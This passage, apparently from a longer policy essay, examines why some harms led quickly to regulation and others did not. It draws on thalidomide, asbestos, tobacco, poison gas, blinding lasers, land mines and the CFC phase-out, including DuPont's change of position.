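| The FDA must approve a drug before sale | It would have helped, since Kelsey had only been able to delay the drug by finding fault with the application |
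| Researchers must usually get patients' consent, and the FDA oversees trials | Probably in part, since some American mothers got the drug through the company's trials |
| The FDA regulates prescription-drug advertising | No |

The law only partly matched the harm. Its best-known provision, the requirement to prove that a drug works, came from Kefauver's complaint that people were paying for useless medicines. Congress dropped his plan to weaken drug patents, which would have cost the companies more.

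The number of victims doesn't explain the speed of the response. West Germany had thousands of victims but didn't require official approval of a drug's safety and effectiveness until a 1976 law. The United States had far fewer, but it already had a drug agency, a bill in Congress and a senator who had been working on the subject for three years.

### How often disasters change the law

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 law, notes that scholars routinely trace new regulations to crises, tragedies or scandals. But anyone who works backward from the laws will miss the disasters that no law followed.

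A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared several kinds in *After Disaster* (1997). Earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention, partly because seismologists and engineers had organized and had proposals ready. No comparable group had formed around hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

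Oil spills have led to similarly uneven regulation. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska, and the next year Congress passed a law on liability and tanker design that it had debated since the 1970s. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing roughly 134 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico. The government reorganized the agency in charge and tightened its rules, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and found that governments responded very differently to similar shocks. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, for example, Germany decided to close its reactors, while France kept its own and made them safer.

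*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more disasters, or worse ones, did not generally improve their policies more than other countries did. This result may not apply to harmful products, because floods and earthquakes have no manufacturer to blame.

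Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in an American state by about 15 percent over the following year. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun controls roughly doubled. In states with Democratic legislatures, mass shootings had no clear effect on the laws that passed.

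These cases don't show how often disasters lead to laws in general. A disaster seems to make legislators more likely to take up a problem, but what they pass depends on who holds power and what proposals are ready. The refinery deaths of 1924 led within months to bans on leaded petrol, but the bans soon lapsed. The drug disasters are therefore unusually favorable examples.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral fiber that resists fire, and manufacturers put it in insulation, cement and brake linings. Inhaled fibers can scar the lungs, a disease called asbestosis. They can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. These diseases usually appear decades after exposure.

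Asbestos mostly hurt people in certain trades, and some doctors noticed early. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died in 1900. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. In 1930 Merewether and Price reported to the British government that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs. Britain issued rules on factory dust the next year, but these did not protect most of the people who later handled asbestos in shipyards and on building sites. In 1955 Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in British factory workers, and in 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma.

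Bans came much later. Iceland banned asbestos in 1983, Germany in 1993, France from 1997 and Britain in 1999. Canada, long a leading exporter, did not ban it until 2018.

The US EPA began work on a rule in 1979 and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. Asbestos companies sued, with support from the governments of Canada and Quebec, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban.

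Judge Smith (1991) explained the decision in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on dangerous chemicals, required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough. The agency had compared a total ban only with no further regulation. It had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, so it could not show that a ban was necessary. It had also ignored the risks of substitutes, some of which also caused cancer.

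The long delay between exposure and illness weakened the EPA's case in two ways. First, economists usually value a future benefit less than an immediate one. The EPA had dated each saved life to the year the worker would have breathed the fibers, but the court said it should use the year of the injury. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death prevented 30 years from now counts for about 0.41 of a death prevented today. Second, the agency had counted only the lives saved over the next 13 years. For asbestos pipe, that was about three lives, at a cost of $128–227 million. The EPA replied that the ban would save more people later, but the judges refused to let benefits the agency had not calculated justify so large a cost.

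After this defeat the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the law for decades, according to Rothschild (2024). But Americans had already begun to give up asbestos because its victims could sue. A worker who fell ill had a diagnosis and a record of where he had worked. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a claim against asbestos manufacturers on behalf of Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation for more than thirty years. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and the largest American producer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

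Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA issued a new ban on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still used in the country. By then the country was using less than 0.1 percent as much raw asbestos as in the early 1970s, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). The last industrial users of the raw fiber were eight chlorine plants owned by three companies. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) notes that the 1989 ban had exempted their industry.

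Converting the eight plants would cost about $2.8–3.4 billion, but the EPA expected most of that to happen anyway. Using a 3 percent discount rate, it put the rule's net effect on the industry between a cost of $7 million a year and a saving of $1 million a year. Preventing the cancer cases it could quantify was worth only about $6,000 a year, because so few people were still exposed. These figures suggest that the ban overcame little competitive pressure. Its main effect was to stop a few remaining companies from delaying, though the slowest conversions can take 12 years.

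The ban is still in force as of December 2026. The EPA dropped a plan to rewrite it in July 2025, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban without deciding whether it was lawful. Judge Engelhardt wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) that no challenger had standing, meaning a proven injury that entitles someone to sue.

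The challengers included chemical companies' associations, which wanted a weaker rule, and a steelworkers' union and several health groups, which wanted a stronger one. According to the lawyer Jon Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), the union had described thousands of exposed workers but identified none of them. Two firefighters' unions also took part, and one cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered this too speculative. A court may therefore not recognize people at risk of a slow disease as identifiable victims, even when they are numerous and easy to describe.

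The asbestos ban could still be struck down in court. In September 2026 the same court struck down an EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. When the court heard the asbestos case in June, a government lawyer said that if the EPA couldn't ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical," according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), a victims' group that took part in the case.

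### Canada's challenge to the French ban

France's ban also threatened foreign producers. France had been the largest European buyer of Canadian chrysotile before the ban, and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect a trade worth CA$200 million, according to edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban*. Canada argued that people could handle asbestos cement safely if they took precautions, an approach it called controlled use.

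The WTO's appeal judges rejected the challenge in March 2001 (*European Communities*, 2001). They noted that international bodies had recognized chrysotile as a cause of cancer since 1977 and that all four scientific experts in the case agreed it was dangerous. They held that each country may choose how much to protect its people's health. France had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos disease, and controlled use would have left some of the risk in place. The judges held that France did not have to quantify that risk. They also said that a trade restriction is easier to justify as necessary when its purpose is more important, and that protecting life is of the highest importance.

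American judges in 1991 and the WTO's judges considered almost the same argument, that careful use of asbestos would be enough, but reached opposite results, largely because the laws differed. The US statute required the EPA to show that milder measures would fail, while trade law let France set a goal that milder measures could not meet.

France could ban asbestos without waiting for other countries, since most of the health benefit went to its own people. Canada's challenge to the ban shows that exporters may still try to stop a country from acting alone. Exporters have also blocked weaker international measures. Since 2006, a few countries have repeatedly stopped the members of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, from listing chrysotile asbestos, which would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent.

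### Tobacco

Smokers die one at a time, usually after decades of smoking, and often from diseases that non-smokers also get. Two large studies in 1950 provided strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. In the United States, Wynder and Graham found that nearly all the men with lung cancer in their study had smoked heavily for years. In Britain, Doll and Hill compared lung cancer patients with other hospital patients of the same sex and similar age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 in the comparison group.

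In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, saying that the link between smoking and lung cancer was unproven and promising to pay for research. The companies competed for customers, but they all had an interest in keeping smokers unsure, and there were few enough of them to organize easily. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product."

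In January 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring a mild warning on cigarette packs. For several years, the law also barred states and federal regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements, which suited the companies.

Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Much cigarette advertising only takes customers from other brands, but a company that stops alone loses sales. Competition therefore made it easier for the companies, like Schelling's hockey players, to accept a rule that bound all of them. They had offered to stop broadcast advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. They also wanted to end the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to carry alongside their advertisements.

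Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a tobacco treaty in May 2003. It commits its 183 parties to measures such as health warnings, limits on advertising and protection from other people's smoke, but it doesn't ban cigarettes. The United States signed it in 2004 and has never ratified it. The WHO estimates that tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers.

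A country that cuts smoking mainly protects its own citizens, so it has little reason to wait for its rivals to do the same. The main obstacles to regulation were domestic, including a profitable industry, tax revenue and addicted voters.

### What made some rules slower

The table measures each delay from the first strong evidence of the harm.

| Harm | First strong evidence | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
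| Elixir Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | US drug law, June 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | November 1961 | US drug law, October 1962 | 11 months |
| Asbestos | 1930 | French ban, 1997 | 67 years |
| Asbestos | 1930 | US ban, 2024 | 94 years |
| Smoking | 1950 | US pack warnings, 1965 | 15 years |
| Smoking | 1950 | WHO treaty, 2003 | 53 years |
| Other people's smoke | 1981 | US ban on smoking on most domestic flights, 1990 | 9 years |

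The delays are not strictly comparable, because the rules did different things. The drug laws set conditions for future products after the dangerous ones were already off the market. A ban on asbestos or cigarettes would have removed a profitable product that millions of people used. The cost of regulation might therefore explain much of the difference in delays that seems to be due to suddenness.

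Latency, the time between exposure and illness, still mattered. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within days or weeks, so doctors could connect the deaths to the drug. Companies could sell asbestos and tobacco for decades before most of the victims fell ill. But latency does not fully explain the delay in regulating asbestos after 1930 and tobacco after 1950, when the evidence was already strong. In those years it delayed regulation more indirectly, because healthy workers and smokers had little reason to campaign and the EPA gave future deaths less weight in its calculations.

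Many victims also had little power. Asbestos workers depended on the industry for their wages, and some didn't know they were ill. In 1949 the company doctor at Johns-Manville advised against telling workers with early signs of asbestosis about their condition, as long as they could still do their jobs. Olson's theory assumes that people know what they stand to gain, but these men could not have organized over an illness their employer was hiding from them.

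Companies also created doubt or kept evidence quiet. In 1935 the president of Raybestos, an American asbestos company, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Secrecy can't fully explain the delay in regulation, because Britain published its evidence in 1930 and still took 69 years to ban asbestos completely. Doubt probably mattered more for tobacco, where the companies had to persuade the public as well as officials.

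The rule on smoking in planes is a better comparison because it involved the same product, diseases and industry as other tobacco rules. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women had higher rates of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. Flight attendants worked in smoke-filled cabins, had a union, and could tell Congress who was breathing the smoke and where. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours from 1988, and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990. The flight attendants were a small, organized group of victims, but the rule was also easy to comply with, since airlines could keep flying and smokers only had to wait until they landed.

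## Bodily injury and revulsion, in poison gas, blinding lasers and land mines

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued from the campaigns they studied that international campaigns tend to succeed when they are about either legal equality, as with slavery and apartheid, or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short, clear chain of causes leads to whoever is responsible. For example, activists could persuade people to blame the World Bank for the effects of a dam it had paid for, but had more trouble getting them to blame the International Monetary Fund for hunger in countries that borrowed from it. The flight attendants' exposure to smoke was much like the bodily harms Keck and Sikkink described.

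Keck and Sikkink thought that bodily harm to vulnerable people moves others whatever their culture or politics. This claim combines parts of the explanations based on how physical, concentrated and visible a harm is.

In focus groups with professionals who work on human security, the kind of harm mattered to participants, but so did what other groups were doing. Charli Carpenter and colleagues held the focus groups for *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) to learn how leading organizations choose their issues. Human security means protecting people, as opposed to states, from war and other threats. Participants named five influences: the person promoting an issue, the organization deciding whether to adopt it, the political situation, the nature of the issue, and relations among the organizations in the network. When they judged specific proposals, they talked mostly about the nature of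 the issue and relations among organizations.

In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why campaigners sought to ban robotic weapons that did not yet exist rather than depleted uranium ammunition, which was said to harm thousands of people. Keck and Sikkink's theory can partly explain this choice, because scientists dispute how much illness depleted uranium has caused. It less easily explains why campaigners also did not seek a ban on armed drones, which had killed people investigators could name.

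Bob (2009), in *New Human Rights Issues*, objects more broadly that large organizations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch act as gatekeepers, mostly adopting causes that fit their mission, culture and methods. For a long time they neglected India's 160 million Dalits, the people once called untouchables. Amnesty hesitated before campaigning against female genital mutilation, a severe bodily harm to girls, because it had not worked on cultural practices before. Bob adds that scholars have paid too little attention to groups that organize against a campaign, and that people often disagree about what decent behavior requires.

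Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, responded to the complaint that scholars study only admirable campaigns that succeed. He said that some scholars, including Keck and Sikkink, had also looked at failures, and argued that successes are enough to refute skeptics who think moral campaigns never change what states do. This is a good answer to those skeptics, but Price accepted that researchers still needed to do more to compare successes with failures.

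Nearly all weapons injure people, so physical harm alone can't explain why states ban some and keep others. Shell fragments cause physical harm as much as chlorine gas does. But some weapons carry a stigma, a shared judgement that using them is shameful however useful they are.

### Poison gas

People have disapproved of poison for much longer than they have had chemical weapons. France and the Holy Roman Empire banned poisoned bullets in 1675, and in 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Price notes that new rules succeed more easily when campaigners can attach them to old ones, and the ban on gas could build on the older rule against poison.

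The 1899 agreement on poison gas failed within a year of the outbreak of the First World War. French troops tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, with little effect. Scharre and Lamberth report that German commanders feared that France would use gas first, and that false stories in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have added to this fear. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 soldiers. Germany claimed that it had broken no rule, because the agreement covered only projectiles. Britain and France protested, but a few months later Britain was using chlorine too.

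By the end of the war, armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, or about one in 190 of the 17 million who died in the war. Artillery killed far more. Soldiers with masks usually survived a gas attack. About 2 percent of the American soldiers wounded by gas died, a much smaller share than among those wounded by other weapons. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought gas was as fair a weapon as the machine gun.

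Few people agreed with Fries, though he had a case if judged by deaths alone. Gas could take days to suffocate a man, and he couldn't shoot back at it. John Singer Sargent's painting *Gassed* (1919) shows a line of soldiers with bandaged eyes, each holding on to the man in front. In 1925 states adopted the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not making or storing them. Many governments also declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so for them the protocol banned only first use.

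All the major powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War, and Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than chlorine. But armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of Europe, even while their air forces were destroying cities. Stigma, fear of retaliation and the limited value of gas could each help explain this.

Stigma alone doesn't explain much of the restraint in using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. The German government murdered enormous numbers of people in gas chambers, so revulsion can't have been what held it back on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation fits the evidence better, since Japan did use gas against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth give most weight to the limited military value of gas. In 1915 commanders desperately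 hoped it might break a stalemate. By 1939 they knew that it wouldn't decide a battle between armies with masks, and that the enemy would reply in kind. The two explanations are linked, because a commander who expected gas to win the war might have accepted the retaliation.

Most of the well-known uses of lethal gas since 1925 have been against people who couldn't reply in kind.

| User | Target | Could the target reply in kind? |
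|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopia | No |
| Japan, 1937–45 | China | No |
| Egypt, 1960s | One side in Yemen's civil war | No |
| Iraq, 1980s | Iran and Iraqi Kurds | Iran could not at first, and the Kurds never could |
| Syria's government, 2010s | Rebel-held areas, including civilians | No |

The table leaves out the wars in which a country could have used lethal gas with little risk of retaliation in kind and chose not to. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and herbicides but never nerve gas, although they had large stocks of it and North Vietnam had none. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain that restraint well, and stigma probably had something to do with it.

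Restraint also strengthened the stigma. After 1945, as Scharre and Lamberth describe it, people could reason that if the great powers hadn't used gas even in a total war, it must be a weapon that civilized countries don't use. So the stigma that now helps to explain the restraint is partly a result of it. The stigma may also have made gas less useful, if officers who expected never to use it spent little time preparing to.

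The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than the 1925 protocol. It bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and international inspectors check on its members. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Some members have broken the convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but its government continued to use chemical weapons. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, but Russia denied it.

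The convention mostly passes the three tests of success, but it isn't strong evidence that revulsion can overcome competitive pressure, because the great powers had already decided, over several decades, that they could do without the weapon they gave up.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s some were also developing lasers that could burn a distant soldier's retina. Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took up the idea and collected evidence from eye doctors and military experts. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was preparing to buy one that soldiers could fix to a rifle.

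In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers. The United States cancelled its rifle laser at about the same time. No army is known to have used a blinding laser in battle before the ban, so the ban did not follow a sudden disaster or a campaign by victims. Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban one of the most successful on any weapon.

States gave up little by banning blinding lasers because the ban was narrow. It covers lasers specifically designed to permanently blind people using their natural eyesight, with or without glasses. It defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling and incurable loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs, destroy sensors or dazzle people temporarily, and the ban does not apply if a rangefinder happens to blind a soldier. States lost one way of disabling soldiers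 whom they could still shoot, and gained some protection for their own pilots and gunners. The narrow scope also drew a clear line, which Scharre and Lamberth think helped the ban last.

It seems odd to forbid an army to blind a soldier it may kill. A US Army legal memorandum of 1988 made essentially this objection, concluding that lasers would not cause unnecessary suffering because soldiers already faced blinding and death from lawful weapons.

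Supporters of a ban on blinding lasers could point to a principle from 1868, when European states banned small exploding bullets on the ground that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces. On this view, an injury is excessive if it goes beyond what is needed to take a soldier out of the fight. Permanent blindness goes beyond that because it continues after the war ends. Most soldiers who survive being shot recover at least partly, but doctors can't repair a burned retina, so a blinding laser would disable almost everyone it hit for life.

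These are good reasons to think that blinding is worse than an ordinary wound, but not that it is worse than death, since most blinded soldiers would presumably rather be alive. Blinding may revolt people more than killing partly because blind veterans live among the public for decades, and partly because being blind is easier to imagine than being dead. The revulsion was strong enough to bring about a ban that required states to give up very little. Nobody knows whether it would have been strong enough if armies had been winning battles with lasers.

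### Anti-personnel land mines

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes close, and they can do so for decades after a war. About 84 percent of the people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025 were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Since 1999, children have made up 36 percent of the civilian victims whose age is known. These victims fit Keck and Sikkink's description of vulnerable people. The chain of causes is also short, as when a child steps on a mine and loses a leg. It's often harder to say which army laid the mine, so campaigners blamed the weapon itself.

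By the mid-1990s, talks at the United Nations had produced only modest limits on land mines, because every state had to agree. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a total ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other governments at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries did. Members must never use, make, store or transfer the mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

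The United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas stayed out of the treaty banning land mines. The United States had wanted an exception for the mines that help defend South Korea. In 2003, Price wondered whether treaties made without the great powers might turn out to be hollow victories.

The promises to give up land mines had some effect. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and for years even the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided using them. This suggests that the stigma spread beyond the treaty's members. But many members gave up little because they had no enemy likely to invade them, like the country in the earlier example that would have shown restraint without a treaty.

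The countries near Russia had more to lose from giving up mines. Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. In 2025 it decided to leave, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. According to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), the three Baltic states gave notice on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on February 20, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the five withdrawals as the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

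All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study of Finland by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, finds that the main reason for Finland's withdrawal was that its planners had changed their view of how Russia fights after watching the war in Ukraine. Political changes in Finland and the United States also mattered, as did Finland's population and economy.

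Ukraine is still a member but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. It can't leave during the war, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war is over. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, calls the suspension unlawful, since the treaty applies in all circumstances. A speaker quoted in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDR Press conference* (2025) made the same argument and contrasted Ukraine with the five countries that left legally because they were at peace. The withdrawal rule therefore made leaving easiest for countries that didn't yet need the mines.

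The treaty still had 162 members in late 2026, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands had recently joined. Casualties reached 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, but the withdrawals didn't cause the rise. Myanmar, with 1,891, and Syria, with 1,602, had the most casualties, and neither has ever been a member. The effects of the withdrawals are still to come. Finland is moving to restart production and make a million mines, as Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) says Poland and Finland together plan to make millions.

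### When a rival keeps the weapon

The five countries that left the mine treaty have not tried to leave the bans on chemical weapons or blinding lasers. The threat from Russia alone can't explain the difference, because it is the same in all three cases. Mines are more useful to these countries, because a small army can use them to slow an invader along a long border. Russia was also already laying mines despite their restraint, whereas a country that refrains from using gas can at least hope that its enemy will do the same.

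The kind of injury doesn't explain the difference either. Mines tear off limbs, mostly those of civilians, and the campaign to ban them was one of the most successful in the history of disarmament. If revulsion at bodily harm could preserve a ban when threats rise, it should have preserved this one. Bodily injury seems to provide a reason for a ban that people in many countries can share, and a stigma that discourages the use of a weapon when its value is modest. Scharre and Lamberth go further and argue that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in battle. Vietnam suggests that this is a little too strong, but the mine withdrawals mostly support it.

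Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, so it may have risked less by staying, but its decision shows that governments near Russia had some choice.

Stigma affected how the others left. The five countries gave formal notice, waited six months and promised to keep protecting civilians, while Ukraine claimed a right to suspend the treaty instead of openly breaking it. At least 22 members, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates objected to the withdrawals, but none of the five reversed its decision.

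## The cost of stopping, in ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases

The cost of giving up CFCs fell over time. In the 1970s the chemical industry predicted that a ban would do great economic damage, but by the late 1980s the largest producer, the American company DuPont, was calling for worldwide limits. Finland, by contrast, gave up land mines while they seemed unnecessary and went back to them when doing without them became too dangerous.

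Thomas Midgley, whose laboratory had developed leaded petrol, also led the team at General Motors that developed CFCs in the late 1920s. CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. DuPont sold them as Freon, and by the 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts.

### The theory of 1974 and the ban on sprays

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they stay in the air for decades. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out how they destroy ozone. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that atom to a stray oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule.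 One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way.

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1 percent of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. But nobody had yet observed any loss from CFCs, and a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative." DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they threatened health.

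Sunstein reports that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, without waiting for the research. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power over chemicals that might damage the ozone layer, and the next year the agency banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent.

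Sunstein gives two reasons for the public's reaction. People could easily picture skin cancer, and giving up spray cans cost them almost nothing, since deodorant also comes in a stick. The second reason seems to have mattered more. The CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners threatened the ozone layer in the same way, but Americans kept both, and Congress put off regulating those uses because there was no substitute for the CFCs.

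The ban on CFC sprays also faced little competitive pressure, because Johnson Wax and others had already stopped using CFCs at their own expense.

### Europe refuses

The governments of the European Community thought the theory too weak to justify the expense of a ban. They adopted voluntary codes instead, after industry warned that rules could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The British government was especially receptive to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, whose exports earned foreign currency.

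European companies therefore went on selling CFCs for sprays while the American market shrank. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. Acting alone had cost them something, but probably little of the loss was leakage. Most of the customers they lost were Americans who had stopped using CFC sprays, and foreign companies could not win these customers because the ban applied to CFCs from any producer. CFCs were also cheap compared with the cost of shipping them, so companies mostly sold them near where they made them.

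The scientific case then weakened for a few years. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but it lowered the estimate to 2–4 percent in its 1982 and 1983 reports. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known this in 1977. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

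In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFC sprays, began asking other countries to do the same. This would have added no costs for Americans. The Europeans preferred a limit on the capacity of CFC factories, which they had already adopted and which left them room to grow. Each side was asking the other to accept a rule it already followed itself, and the talks stalled.

### The ozone hole

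In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Models had predicted a slow, slight decline, and nobody could explain such a large loss. Satellite measurements showed that the ozone hole was as large as the United States.

Scientists could measure the ozone hole reliably, and it made a striking picture, though nobody could see it without instruments and hardly anyone lived under it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole attracted attention that a declining trend never could have. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, doubts that public alarm mattered much. In an American poll taken just after countries agreed on the treaty, ozone depletion ranked only 14th of 28 environmental problems. Both could be right if the hole mainly alarmed scientists, officials and negotiators, who had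 just seen their models fail.

When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists had not yet traced the ozone hole to its cause, and some still thought natural changes in the atmosphere might explain it. Within weeks, results from research flights over Antarctica linked the loss to chlorine. In the terms used for lead, the harm had medium visibility. Governments signed with about as much evidence as the EPA had when it adopted its strictest lead limits, but after a much shorter delay.

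### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modeled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in nearly every scenario. An industry association that DuPont belonged to announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFCs, and that September DuPont did too. DuPont's announcement divided the industry, and European producers suspected that the company had secretly developed substitutes.

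Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests had changed. After the spray ban, American producers had more factories than they needed and could not raise their prices, so CFCs earned little. Substitutes were expected to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. Buyers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18.

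DuPont could not make this change alone. It had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, later wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Much like the hockey players who wanted a helmet rule, DuPont could gain from stopping only if its rivals had to stop too.

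DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. A treaty was likely to be milder than an American rule and, unlike one, would also bind ICI. DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years to make the change, and it accepted the treaty's halving of production as better than a faster phase-out at home.

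DuPont denied that money had decided its choice to stop making CFCs. In February 1988 a group of senators asked it to keep its old promise to stop, and it replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. In March an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision during that week.

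That may be true of the week, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had made its main commercial decision two years earlier. Sunstein considers the reasons for the 1986 decision unclear. He thinks concern for DuPont's public image also played a part, since CFCs were not very profitable and brought in only about 2 percent of its sales. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that many observers at the time suspected a commercial motive. The main patents on Freon had run out decades earlier, contrary to a popular story that DuPont backed the ban because they were expiring.

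Profit best explains why DuPont asked for a limit that covered everyone, because only such a limit would create a market for substitutes. New evidence of harm could explain why it wanted to make fewer CFCs, but a company moved only by that evidence could have stopped on its own.

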